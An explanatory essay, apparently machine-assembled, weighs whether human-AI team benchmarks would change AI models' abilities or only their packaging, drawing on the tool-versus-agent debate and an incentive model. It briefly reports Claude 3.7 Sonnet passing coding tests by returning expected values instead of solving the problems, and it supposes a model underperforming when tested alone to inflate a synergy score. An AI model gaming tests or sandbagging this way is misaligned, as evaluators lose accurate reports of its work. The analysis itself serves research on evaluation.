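# Can evaluation metrics change what AI models can do, or only how they are packaged?

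## What would it mean for a metric to change capabilities rather than packaging?

In machine learning, an evaluation metric is a rule that turns a model's performance on a set of tasks into a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with such a rule attached. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use the same scores to judge which problems AI can now solve. Most popular benchmarks give the model an input and score its output, with no person taking part.

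Some researchers think this habit steers AI toward replacing people, and they want to give more weight to scores that measure how much a model helps someone. Their proposal (metric reform) assumes that developers build what the field measures. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether developers would train different abilities into their models or sell much the same models in different products.

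Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) present the best-known form of the proposal in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. They call for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and a model solve a task together and receive a joint score. In the simplest case, many people do a writing or coding task, each with one of several models, and the evaluator compares the results. The project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, adds that such a test must specify who the people are, what they and the model can see and do, and how the scoring works, including any limits on time and computation.

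Haupt and Brynjolfsson expect centaur evaluations to turn machine learning toward augmenting people and away from replacing them. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab page, Haupt argues that if researchers measure how well models do human tasks, they will improve models at those tasks and not at working with humans. As a result, he says, "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily." This prediction is untested, because the lab's own centaur evaluations were still in preparation in late 2026 and nobody has yet observed how developers respond to them. It is also unclear whether the prediction concerns the model or the software around it, since putting an unchanged model in a better text editor would also make the system more "human-augmenting".

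Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They expect team evaluation to change the models themselves, "directly promoting prosocial AI capabilities", and name some that current benchmarks undervalue: asking a collaborator good questions, helping people learn, and stimulating curiosity.

### Layers of a system, and four possible effects

A developer can change an AI system at several layers. In initial training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then adjusts those weights using examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to a good outcome. The next layer is the harness, or scaffold, which is software that runs the trained model in a loop with tools, memory and instructions. The outermost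 layer is the interface and its permissions, which determine what the user sees and which actions need the user's approval. A model becomes an agent when its harness lets it choose and carry out many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one.

Packaging is everything around a model's fixed weights, from the harness to the product description, and it can change scores substantially. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two harnesses on *JobBench*, a benchmark of professional work. The same weights scored 36.9 out of 100 in Claude Code and 30.6 in OpenClaw.

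Changing a model's weights through post-training can alter its capability or its propensity. Its capability is what it can do when people prompt it, equip it with tools and lightly fine-tune it as well as they know how. Its propensity is what it tends to do by default, such as asking before acting or pressing on alone. Suppose a developer trains a model to check with the user before deleting files, and a one-line instruction makes it stop checking. The training changed the model's weights and propensity, but not its capability.

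A new metric could therefore have any of four effects, or a mixture of them.

| Effect | What differs because of the metric | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do at its best | Old and new models still differ after testers have prompted, equipped and lightly fine-tuned both |
| Propensity | What the model does by default | The models behave differently in the same harness, but instructions or light fine-tuning close the gap |
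| Packaging only | Harness, interface, permissions or product description | The old weights do as well as the new release once testers put them in the new packaging |
| None | Nothing, except perhaps which scores the company advertises | Developers who adopt the metric ship the same models and products as those who ignore it |

In a hypothetical example, a developer adopts a score for helpfulness to a human partner, and its next release raises that score from 20 to 32. Testers first run the old weights in the new packaging and get 24, so packaging accounts for 4 of the 12 points. They then fine-tune the old model on a few hundred examples of good collaboration, and its score rises to 30, so propensity accounts for another 6. The last 2 points reflect a difference in capability, or at least one that light fine-tuning did not remove. The split is rough because packaging built for the new model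 may suit the old one badly, and because there is no agreed limit on how much fine-tuning counts as light.

Even a clean split between changes in capability and changes in packaging would not show that the metric caused either one. Models improve from one release to the next whatever the field measures, so the comparison also needs a developer who did not adopt the metric. Such comparisons are hard to find because a few companies train the leading models and all of them read the same leaderboards.

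Kulveit and colleagues propose a first trial in which participants would fix real software issues from public code repositories under one of four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, both working together live, or both taking turns. The trial would show how much the collaboration adds, but not whether a later gain came from the weights or from the packaging, because the design varies the person's involvement and leaves the layers of the system unchanged.

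In answering the objection that their programme is ordinary research on human-computer interaction, Kulveit and colleagues write that good team benchmarks would create an incentive to improve team performance. The improvements might be new training methods, they say, but could "equally" be scaffolding, steering of the model while it runs, or curation of datasets. Scaffolding is packaging, and steering also leaves the trained weights unchanged. Curated data changes the weights if the developer trains on it, though whether it changes capability or only propensity depends on the data. So Kulveit and colleagues, who make the strongest claim for capabilities, also allow that their benchmark could succeed by its own measure without producing any new ones.

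"Change" is also ambiguous. Developers might give models an ability to assist that they lacked, or they might leave models less able to work alone than they would otherwise have been, because training effort went elsewhere. Proponents mostly promise the first effect. People who worry about powerful agents care more about the second, but critics doubt it would happen, arguing that people can readily turn a capable assistant into an agent.

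### Scoring a model alone, scoring a model's help

An autonomous metric measures what a model completes without a person taking part in the task. The best-known example is the time horizon maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR first times people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks on their own. It fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half.

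*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart. It also reports that in November 2026, after adding far longer and more open-ended tasks, METR found some abilities still growing exponentially but models weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. The horizons of individual models are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human timings could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

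An assistive metric measures how much a model's help improves the result of a person, or of a weaker worker standing in for one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes it with a production function from economics, Y = f(K, L), where Y is the performance of the person and model together, K is the compute budget, and L is the minutes of human time. Setting one input to zero gives the baselines, f(0, L) for the person alone and f(K, 0) for the model alone. Uplift, the gain in a person's performance from using the model, is f(K, L) − f(0, L). The lab also recommends reporting f(K, L) − f(K, 0), which measures what the person adds to the model.

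These comparisons can give opposite results. In a hypothetical example, a person alone scores 50, model A alone scores 80, and the two together score 70. The model has helped the person, with an uplift of 20 points, but the team scores 10 points lower than the model alone, perhaps because the person overruled correct answers. A second model, B, scores lower than A alone but nearly as high as A when working with the person.

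| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 | 50 |
| Model alone | 80 | 60 |
| Together | 70 | 68 |
| Uplift (together minus person alone) | 20 | 18 |
| Synergy (together minus the better of the two alone) | −10 | 8 |

A scores higher on uplift, and B scores higher on synergy. Both are scores for a human-AI team, but a developer would have different reasons to train for one than for the other.

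Uplift has a loophole, because a person can hand the whole task to the model. If the person working with model A does this and submits whatever comes back, the team scores 80 and uplift rises to 30. Any improvement in what A can do alone then raises uplift further. Unless the interface or the task prevents a full handover, the easiest way to a high uplift score may be to train a model that works better alone. Penalizing human time favors the handover even more.

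Measuring synergy closes that route, but a model can then score higher by doing worse alone. If model A's solo score falls from 80 to 60 while the team's score stays at 70, its synergy rises from −10 to +10, although nobody has received any more help. This metric rewards weaker autonomous performance, which some advocates of metric reform may want. But it equally rewards a model that merely holds back when tested alone, which would be a change in propensity rather than capability.

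Some of the other measures that Kulveit and colleagues list are harder to satisfy by handing the whole task to the AI. Their proposed trial would test participants without assistance before and after a session with the AI, to see whether they had learned anything. A person who delegated everything would probably show little gain. This kind of score takes more work to collect, and it measures teaching, which is only one of the things people want from an assistant.

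Another remedy is to choose tasks that a model cannot finish alone. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) does this for coding. The researchers wrote 45 task templates with vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, and kept a template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its instances and each of several leading models at most 10%. In their study of 45 experienced programmers, models alone passed 0.67% of tasks, so a participant would have gained almost nothing by handing over the whole task. People alone passed 18.89%, and people working with models passed 31.11%.

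The near-zero score for models alone results from the filter, though, so it is weak evidence about coding in general. It also may not apply to later models, because the filter used the models available at the time. A later model that could interpret vague requirements by itself would presumably do well with a partner too, and handing the task over to it would work again. Luo and colleagues do not treat this as a design failure. They supply 450 fixed tasks for scoring models alone, and they present their findings as a guide for "research into fully autonomous coding agents", among other uses. A developer could use a collaboration benchmark to find out what its agents still need a person for.

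### Reform in name only

Researchers can also change how they describe a benchmark while keeping an autonomous metric. JobBench is a clear case. Li and colleagues object that existing workplace benchmarks choose tasks for their economic value, which results in "a replacement story". They start instead from a survey in which more than 1,500 American workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like an AI agent to take over each duty of their job. They ranked the occupations with an average rating above 3 by total wages, picked 35, and built 130 tasks from duties that workers wanted AI to take over. One task for a reporter involves checking water-quality records across several years and sources.

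Each agent gets a folder of files, an instruction and 60 minutes. It runs in what Li and colleagues call "non-interactive headless agentic mode", so it can't ask anyone questions. A language model then grades the finished documents against a list of criteria, about 36 per task on average, and gives credit for a group of criteria only if the agent meets all of them. The best result was 45.9%, from Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The newest models in the comparison date from April 2026, so the best result has probably risen since.

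This arguably serves workers, who may be glad to lose the duties they dislike, and a developer who cares which work gets automated might train on different tasks. But the score doesn't include any person's performance, and Li and colleagues list real-time collaboration among the things their study does not represent. For a developer, the benchmark mostly adds difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.0 on GDPval, the best-known benchmark that selects tasks by economic value, and 38.9 on the main set of JobBench tasks, where the files are messier and sometimes contradict each other. To close that gap, a developer would have to build an agent that reconciles conflicting sources for longer without help.

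## Why do critics expect assistive metrics to change only the packaging?

Critics argue that to give good advice, a model has to know which actions would achieve what its user wants, and that a short program can then carry out the advice without consulting the user. If that is right, a developer who trains a better assistant has also trained a better agent, and adopting assistive metrics changes little except whether a person or a program acts on the advice. The argument predates today's language models and comes from a dispute in the early 2010s over whether very capable AI would be safer if it only made recommendations.

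### Tools that recommend and agents that act

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI that recommends actions instead of taking them. He did so in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and the relevant part also circulated separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driving to the user. He described tools and agents as two-step programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a set of data. A tool then shows the user its calculation, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all existing software, and probably in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI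 with abilities as broad as a person's. He thought they could then leave out the instructions for acting and have an extraordinarily useful system at far less risk.

But if the steps separate so easily, someone else can put the instructions for acting back in. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had raised this with Karnofsky a year earlier, in a phone call and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky had sketched, in a few lines of code, a "Google Maps AGI" that would predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome against the user's goal, and report the action with the highest score. Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to add a main loop that used the predictor to pursue a goal directly. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because a program that only sends data over a network might accomplish less than a well-funded person with a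 body. He also doubted that people would want to add the loop, writing that hooking up a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", although some companies do build self-driving cars. He considered the system enormously dangerous even without a loop, since it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a planner that only makes suggestions would have mostly the same parts as an agent: "The insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides." He counted four components in Karnofsky's sketch that nobody knew how to build. One works out what the user wants, one models the world, one finds good plans without checking every possible plan, and one explains the chosen plan to the user. An agent needs at least the first three. Yudkowsky also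 argued that people notice the programs that consult them, but most programs don't, because human advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. For example, a computer doesn't ask before reallocating memory, and a trading program doesn't ask before placing an order within microseconds.

Yudkowsky raised the explaining component for another reason, but it also matters for metric reform. When the chess computer Deep Blue picks a pawn move, the full justification is a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. Turning that tree into something a player could learn from is hard, and Deep Blue didn't have to do it to win. A metric that rewarded good explanations might therefore produce a new capability, but it would leave the planner in place, so the resulting model could act as capably as before. Proponents of metric reform would get the abilities they hope for, but the change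 would not address worries about powerful agents.

Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher who works on AI risk, suggested in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend its own conversion into an agent. If its owner asks for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which is often the most effective of them. The best plan for almost any goal would then be one in which the AI acts as an agent. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could copy the AI's software into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the AI so often that it was running things in practice. One objection in the discussion under the post is that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would not create an agent that never stops. The reply is that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Whether this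 would happen outside a toy example remained open. The case against metric reform doesn't depend on it, because people who want an agent can build the loop without a suggestion from the tool.

### Gwern's two claims

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. The two reasons have different implications for metrics.

Gwern argues on economic grounds that agents are worth more to their users. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part takes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The human's share of the total time also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a model takes ten minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes ten minutes to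 check it. Removing the lawyer halves the total time. Once a better model drafts the contract in one minute, removing the lawyer cuts the total from eleven minutes to one.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, players at first chose moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Synergy had presumably become negative. But chess is a poor guide to work in which people know things the model doesn't. Gwern also accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents.

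Gwern also claims that acting makes a system better at learning and computing, so agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. His short proof is that an agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. He admits that one can accept the proof and still think the best tool and the best agent are equally intelligent.

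The evidence that agents do better comes from examples. One is active learning, in which a system chooses its own training data. Suppose it has to find a boundary between 0 and 1 by asking whether points lie above or below it. With random points, it needs roughly a thousand answers to locate the boundary to within a thousandth. If it can choose each point, it needs only about ten, because it can halve the remaining interval every time. Another is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern also notes that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

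He uses "action" very broadly in many of his other examples. He counts attention, which lets a neural network give some parts of its input more weight than others, as an action inside the computation. By that standard every modern language model is an agent, even one that only answers questions. These examples support the view that selective computation helps, but not that a model must carry out long tasks alone to become a good adviser. AlphaGo is more relevant to that second claim because it learned from the consequences of its own moves.

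The economic claim would hold even if assistants and agents had identical weights, so it fits the prediction that only packaging will change. The claim about intelligence concerns the weights, and if it is true of language models, that prediction understates the change. A developer who wanted the highest assistive score would then train the model by having it act, because this produces the best adviser, and would end up with a stronger agent too. Gwern describes a similar case at YouTube, where engineers replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to learn from the later effects of its recommendations. Viewers still chose from a list of suggestions, but the lead researcher called the new system YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years.

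*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related claim that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem. Nobody at Anthropic wanted that tendency, so the example shows that training for results can have unintended effects, but it is weak evidence that such training turns assistants into agents.

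The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he rejects the claim about intelligence. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training very large models to predict static data. He describes a chatbot like GPT-3.5 as a predictor, which took nearly all the training computation, plus a light "adapter" that makes it useful, so the part that supplies the intelligence need not be an agent.

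This is a good reply to Gwern, but it also supports the case of those who criticize metric reform. If the adapter is light, someone can easily replace one made for conversation with one made for autonomous work. Barak's description fits models of the GPT-3.5 generation best. As a developer spends more on reinforcement learning, more of the model's ability may come from that stage, and the choice of training tasks matters more.

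### The argument in four premises

The critics' argument can be put in four premises:

1. A good adviser must know which actions reach a goal.
2. A loop can carry out the adviser's top recommendation, observe the result, and ask again.
3. The loop is cheap.
4. Someone gains by running it.

The first three premises imply that the assistant already has an agent's capability, whatever it does by default. The fourth is that people will use it as an agent. Even if a company refused to sell agents, the first three premises would still hold for anyone who got hold of its weights.

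The first premise holds only when the model supplies the knowledge and the person supplies none. Suppose a factory manager gets advice from a model to renegotiate with a supplier. The manager knows whom to call, what the supplier is afraid of, and when to drop the subject. The advice may be valuable even if the model lacks all of this knowledge. A model could also help without recommending anything, by producing a question that makes the manager notice a mistake.

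The programming study by Luo and colleagues already shows that a model can be a useful assistant on a task without being a capable agent on it, though its filtered tasks can't show how common such help is. The premise that a model able to help with a task could also do it is more likely to hold when the advice is so detailed that someone without expertise could follow it. How much of an assistive score comes from such advice would have to be measured.

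For work on a computer, the second premise is nearly true by definition, because the recommendation and the command can be the same line of text. It is less obvious for physical work. Reliability is another difficulty. Suppose each recommendation is right 98% of the time and a task takes 50 steps. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the loop finishes without a mistake in about 36% of attempts. A person who corrects half the errors raises that to about 61%. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes would need the person less, but a developer who trains a model only to assist may never teach it to do so.

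The third premise is entirely empirical. Tallinn called the loop trivial when discussing a hypothetical oracle that was already powerful enough, in principle, to improve itself. Barak was roughly describing how developers build chatbots. Neither measured how much work it takes to turn a particular assistant into an agent.

The fourth premise is also empirical and has the most support so far. In 2023, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked readers of an online forum to judge the old predictions. One reader gave Karnofsky credit for more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning, because companies were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* points out that by 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI were all promoting agents, and that users and investors were asking for them.

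But companies behaved that way under the metrics they had, and an advocate of metric reform would say those metrics are part of the reason. Karnofsky responded differently to the worry that people would build agents to gain power. He recommended security measures to stop anyone from launching unsafe agents. These measures would make the fourth premise false by restricting what people may run, while leaving the model as capable as before.

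### Systems designed to remain tools

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that researchers usually picture very advanced AI as a rational agent with goals, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He proposes thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive collection of AI services instead. Gwern summarizes the economic part of Drexler's argument as a prediction that narrow tools will win out despite the benefits of agency.

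If the services are narrow, the first premise fails for each of them. A translation service can be excellent without any knowledge of how to run a company. But a harness could call many services in turn, and whatever chose among them would need knowledge of which actions reach the goal. Drexler's picture also offers little protection with current assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because each relies on general models that can advise on both translation and company strategy.

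In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further and propose a general system that would not be an agent. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain what people have observed. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y given X. It keeps no memory between questions.

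Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, "affordances" (ways of acting in the world), and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to reporting probabilities, and aims to eliminate the goals. If training worked perfectly, each question would have only one correct probability, and the system could not pick an answer for its effect on the world. They acknowledge that real training would only approximate this.

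A loop could supply most of what the design leaves out. The harness would keep the memory, tools would provide the affordances, and the person who wrote the loop would put a goal into the questions. The inference machine does much the same job as the prediction function in Karnofsky's sketch, the component that Tallinn proposed to put in a loop.

Still, the loop would be harder to build around a predictor than around an ordinary assistant, because an assistant has already searched through the possible actions and picked one, while a predictor only evaluates the actions it is given. Karnofsky's sketch got around this by scoring every possible action, but Yudkowsky noted that even Google Maps can't check every route. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible plans. The loop would therefore need a good planner, though an ordinary language model could perhaps suggest candidate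 plans.

Bengio and colleagues themselves intend to put the Scientist AI in a loop, as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action violates any plausible reading of a safety specification, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability were above a threshold. The combined system would still be an agent. In the short term, they plan to make the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, so its weights would start out much like those of the agents it checks.

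The Scientist AI proposal gives some reason to think developers could train capable systems with less agency if they chose a training objective for that purpose. But assistive metrics would not make them choose it, because a Scientist AI and a model trained by reinforcement learning would get the same score if they gave people equally useful answers.

### One person's automation is another's augmentation

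The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb make a similar criticism in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). They doubt that technologies can be usefully sorted into those that automate work and those that augment workers, because one technology can do both to different people. London taxi drivers used to spend three to four years memorizing the city's streets. Digital maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, automated this part of the job, which was the hardest. Anyone with a phone now had the skill, and taxi drivers' wages fell. The maps also allowed almost anyone with a car to do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone.

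In their formal model, a job has two tasks, and its output equals the smaller of the two tasks' outputs, so doing only one is worthless. Skilled workers do both tasks well, while unskilled workers do only the second well. An AI then takes over the first task. In a hypothetical example, unskilled workers earn 0.6 elsewhere and skilled workers earn up to 1. After subtracting the costs of the AI and of splitting up the job, each worker's output is worth 0.84, all of which goes to the worker. If there are two unskilled workers for every skilled one, most workers' pay rises from 0.6 to 0.84. If all workers were skilled, the same AI could cut everyone's pay from 1 to 0.84, so its effect depends on the workforce.

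Assistive metrics are harder to interpret because their results depend on who uses the AI. Agrawal and colleagues discuss an AI that suggests replies to technical support workers during calls. The newest and least productive workers improved substantially, while the best hardly improved at all. A developer could therefore raise the AI's score by testing it with beginners instead of experts, without changing the model.

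Agrawal and colleagues conclude that researchers should look at the outcomes of AI and worry less about whether an application aims to automate a human task. It seems to follow, though they don't put it this way, that no developer can build AI that only augments people. If a model navigates well enough to help people who can't find their way, it also devalues the skill of those who can. This inference works when the model helps by doing part of the job, but it is less convincing when the model's help is a lesson or a good question.

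Those who favor steering don't need a clean boundary between automation and augmentation. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, executives and policymakers currently have "excess incentives for automation", and that people whom AI augments keep the power to insist on a share of the value. His claim concerns the balance of effort, which a metric could shift even if every ability has some automating use. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who complains that AI for schools mostly automates teachers' work, such as grading. He would like AI that helps teachers adapt their material to each student during a lesson. Both products take over something that teachers now do themselves, but a developer would probably need different training data and tests for each.

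Agrawal and colleagues answer with the examples of computers and the internet, which count as augmenting technologies on the usual definition and mainly benefited people who were already well paid. These examples are a reason to doubt that augmentation reduces inequality, which was a large part of Brynjolfsson's case for it. But they aren't evidence of whether a different benchmark would have led engineers to build different machines.

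## When does a new score change what developers train?

In a standard economic model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure and reward only some of them, so the worker shifts effort toward whatever earns the reward. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI, with a benchmark designer as the employer and an AI developer as the worker. Andreas Haupt, the first author, also co-wrote the proposal for centaur evaluations. The paper's incentive model is useful to both sides of the argument about metric reform, because it shows that much of their dispute is about how far the training that raises an assistive score also raises an autonomous one.

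### From published weights to training effort

In the incentive model, the designer has m benchmark items, which can be single questions or whole tests, and publishes a weight for each. The developer then decides how much effort to put into n activities, such as initial training, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning. Effort produces scores according to

y = Aa + ε

The list a holds the developer's effort on each of n activities, and the list y holds the resulting scores on m items. The table A has a row for each item and a column for each activity, and each entry is the number of points that one unit of the activity adds to the item's score. The last term, ε, is random noise from training and testing, and it averages zero. A second table, Σ, records how large the noise is for each item and how far the noise in different items moves together.

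Effort costs the developer ½a'Ca. The prime mark turns the column of efforts, a, into a row, so that the product is a single number. C is a table of costs. If it has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere (the identity matrix), the cost is half the sum of the squared efforts. Each further unit of an activity then costs more than the last, but doing more of one activity doesn't make another more expensive. A positive number off the diagonal would mean that it does, for example because both activities need the same engineers or chips.

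The published score is v'y, which is each item's score multiplied by its weight in v and then added up. The developer chooses a to maximize

v'Aa − ½a'Ca − (r/2)v'Σv

The first term is the expected score and the second is the cost of effort. The third is a penalty for risk, where r measures how much the developer dislikes uncertain results. Effort doesn't appear in the third term, so once the weights are public, risk has no influence on how the developer divides its effort. At the best choice, one more unit of any activity adds exactly as much to the score as it costs, which means A'v = Ca. Solving for effort gives a = C⁻¹A'v, where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Multiplying that effort by A gives the expected scores:

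Aa = AC⁻¹A'v = Mv, with M = AC⁻¹A'

M has a row and a column for each item. A diagonal entry is how much an item's score rises when the designer adds a unit of weight to that item, and an off-diagonal entry is how much it rises when the designer adds the weight to a different item. An off-diagonal entry is large if some activity that takes little effort improves both items, and zero if the two have nothing in common. It can also be negative, because an activity that improves one item harms the other or because the two compete for resources.

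If one item is an autonomous score and the other an assistive score, critics of metric reform are in effect claiming that the off-diagonal entry of M is nearly as large as the diagonal ones, so that a developer who trains only for assistance ends up with a capable agent anyway. Reform can hold back autonomous ability only if the off-diagonal entry is much smaller. Haupt and colleagues show that a similar rule holds without the straight-line effects and the simple cost formula, though M then changes with the developer's effort.

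### Moving the weight from autonomy to assistance

A small example with invented numbers, no noise, and the identity matrix for C shows how much depends on that entry. The developer has three activities. General training raises both scores by 1 point per unit of effort. Autonomy training raises only the autonomous score, by s points per unit, and assistance training does the same for the assistive score. The table A is then:

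| | General training | Autonomy training | Assistance training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous score | 1 | s | 0 |
| Assistive score | 1 | 0 | s |

Multiplying A by its own transpose gives M:

| | Per unit of weight on autonomy | Per unit of weight on assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous score | 1 + s² | 1 |
| Assistive score | 1 | 1 + s² |

Suppose the designer starts with a weight of 1 on autonomy and 0 on assistance. The developer puts 1 unit of effort into general training and s units into autonomy training, and the autonomous score is 1 + s². If the designer then moves the whole weight to assistance, the developer switches from autonomy training to assistance training. General training stays at 1 unit because it raises either metric equally. The autonomous score falls to 1, which is 1/(1 + s²) of its original value.

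If a unit of specialized training raises its own score only 0.3 times as much as a unit of general training does (s = 0.3), models keep 92% of their autonomous performance even though nobody rewards it any longer. If it raises that score twice as much (s = 2), they keep only 20%. Critics and advocates of reform could agree on every equation above and still make opposite predictions because they expect different values of s.

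A complete switch is unrealistic because developers also earn money from customers. Suppose the metric accounts for 20% of the developer's reward and the market, which pays for autonomy, accounts for the other 80%. Changing the metric then lowers the weight on autonomy from 1 to 0.8 and raises the weight on what the new metric rewards from 0 to 0.2.

| | s = 0.3 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous score before the change | 1.09 | 5 |
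| Autonomous score after the change | 1.07 | 4.2 |
| Fall in the autonomous score | 2% | 16% |
| Assistive score before the change | 1 | 1 |
| Assistive score after the change | 1.02 | 1.8 |

When s is 2, the autonomous score falls by 16% and the assistive score rises by 80%. A metric with modest influence could therefore help people who want better assistants a lot, but do fairly little for people who worry about agents. The fall equals the metric's share of the reward multiplied by s²/(1 + s²), so in this example it stays below 20% no matter how distinct the two abilities are.

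The effect also depends on whether the new metric replaces an old reward or adds to it. Suppose an assistive benchmark attracts new customers or grants, while the reward for autonomy stays the same. The weights become 1 for autonomy and 0.2 for assistance, and with s at 2 the autonomous score rises from 5 to 5.2, because the extra reward leads developers to do more general training. Competition could have a similar effect. In an extension of their theory, Haupt and colleagues let two developers compete for the higher score. A larger gap between the winner's prize and the loser's multiplies every effort by the same factor without changing the mix, so a popular leaderboard for assistance might increase every kind of training.

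In this theory, a score is whatever the benchmark measures, and an "activity" can be anything that raises it. If redesigning the interface is the easiest way to raise an assistive score, the developer will do that and leave the model's weights unchanged. An 80% fall in an autonomous score would also be weak evidence of how much work someone else would need to restore it.

Noise also affects which weights the designer should choose. Haupt and colleagues find that the best weights are v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where w is how much society values each item. With a single item this simplifies to v = xw/(x + rσ²), where x is how readily the item improves and σ² is the variance of its noise. Without noise, the designer should publish society's valuation as the weight. If rσ² is as large as x, the weight should be half of society's valuation. Scores that involve people are probably noisier than scores for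 a model alone, because participants differ in skill and mood, so even a designer who valued assistance and autonomy equally might have to give assistance less weight. Testing more participants would reduce this noise, but not the noise from chance differences between training runs.

### What small models show about cheap improvements

Haupt and colleagues estimated how much it costs to raise the score on each item of a benchmark collection with each kind of training. This is simpler than estimating M, which they did not do. They used EvoLM, a set of research models that other scientists had trained with varying amounts of each kind of training. Each model has 4 billion weights, which makes it far smaller than commercial models. Three versions differed in the amount of initial training, nine in the number of worked examples used for fine-tuning, and nine in the amount of reinforcement learning.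 For each question, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the probability of a correct answer to the amount of training, and divided the price of a unit of training by the slope.

Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest way to improve 50.3% of the items, reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35.4%, and initial training was cheapest for only 14.3%. Items in the initial-training group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those in the fine-tuning group. Haupt and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that counts every question equally would steer developers toward whatever fine-tuning can fix.

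This somewhat supports the idea that a new metric can change a model's weights, because post-training is the stage a developer can most easily redirect. But a cheap change can also be reversed cheaply. For an item in the middle of the ranking, a 10% improvement cost about $4,200. If assistive scores respond to training on that scale, autonomous scores may too, and anyone who holds the weights could pay to train in what the developer had left out. In that case, the metric would have changed the model's propensity but not its capability.

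The estimates are rough. The fine-tuning examples were all mathematics problems, while the test questions ranged from philosophy to nutrition. The researchers excluded 16.4% of the items, including those whose scores fell as training increased, even though a trade-off between abilities would produce such falls. They also priced each fine-tuning example at $0.0002, but at their quoted rate of $2.40 per million tokens (fragments of words), a typical 250-token example would cost $0.0006. Tripling the price would presumably make fine-tuning the cheapest option for fewer items. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which way the models' small size biases the results.

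The study's largest gap for the dispute about metric reform is that every item is a multiple-choice question that a model answers alone. The study has no score for how well a model assists people, so it can't be used to estimate the off-diagonal entry between assistance and autonomy. Correlations between scores come closer to measuring that entry, as do direct training experiments.

### SWE-bench and the rise of coding agents

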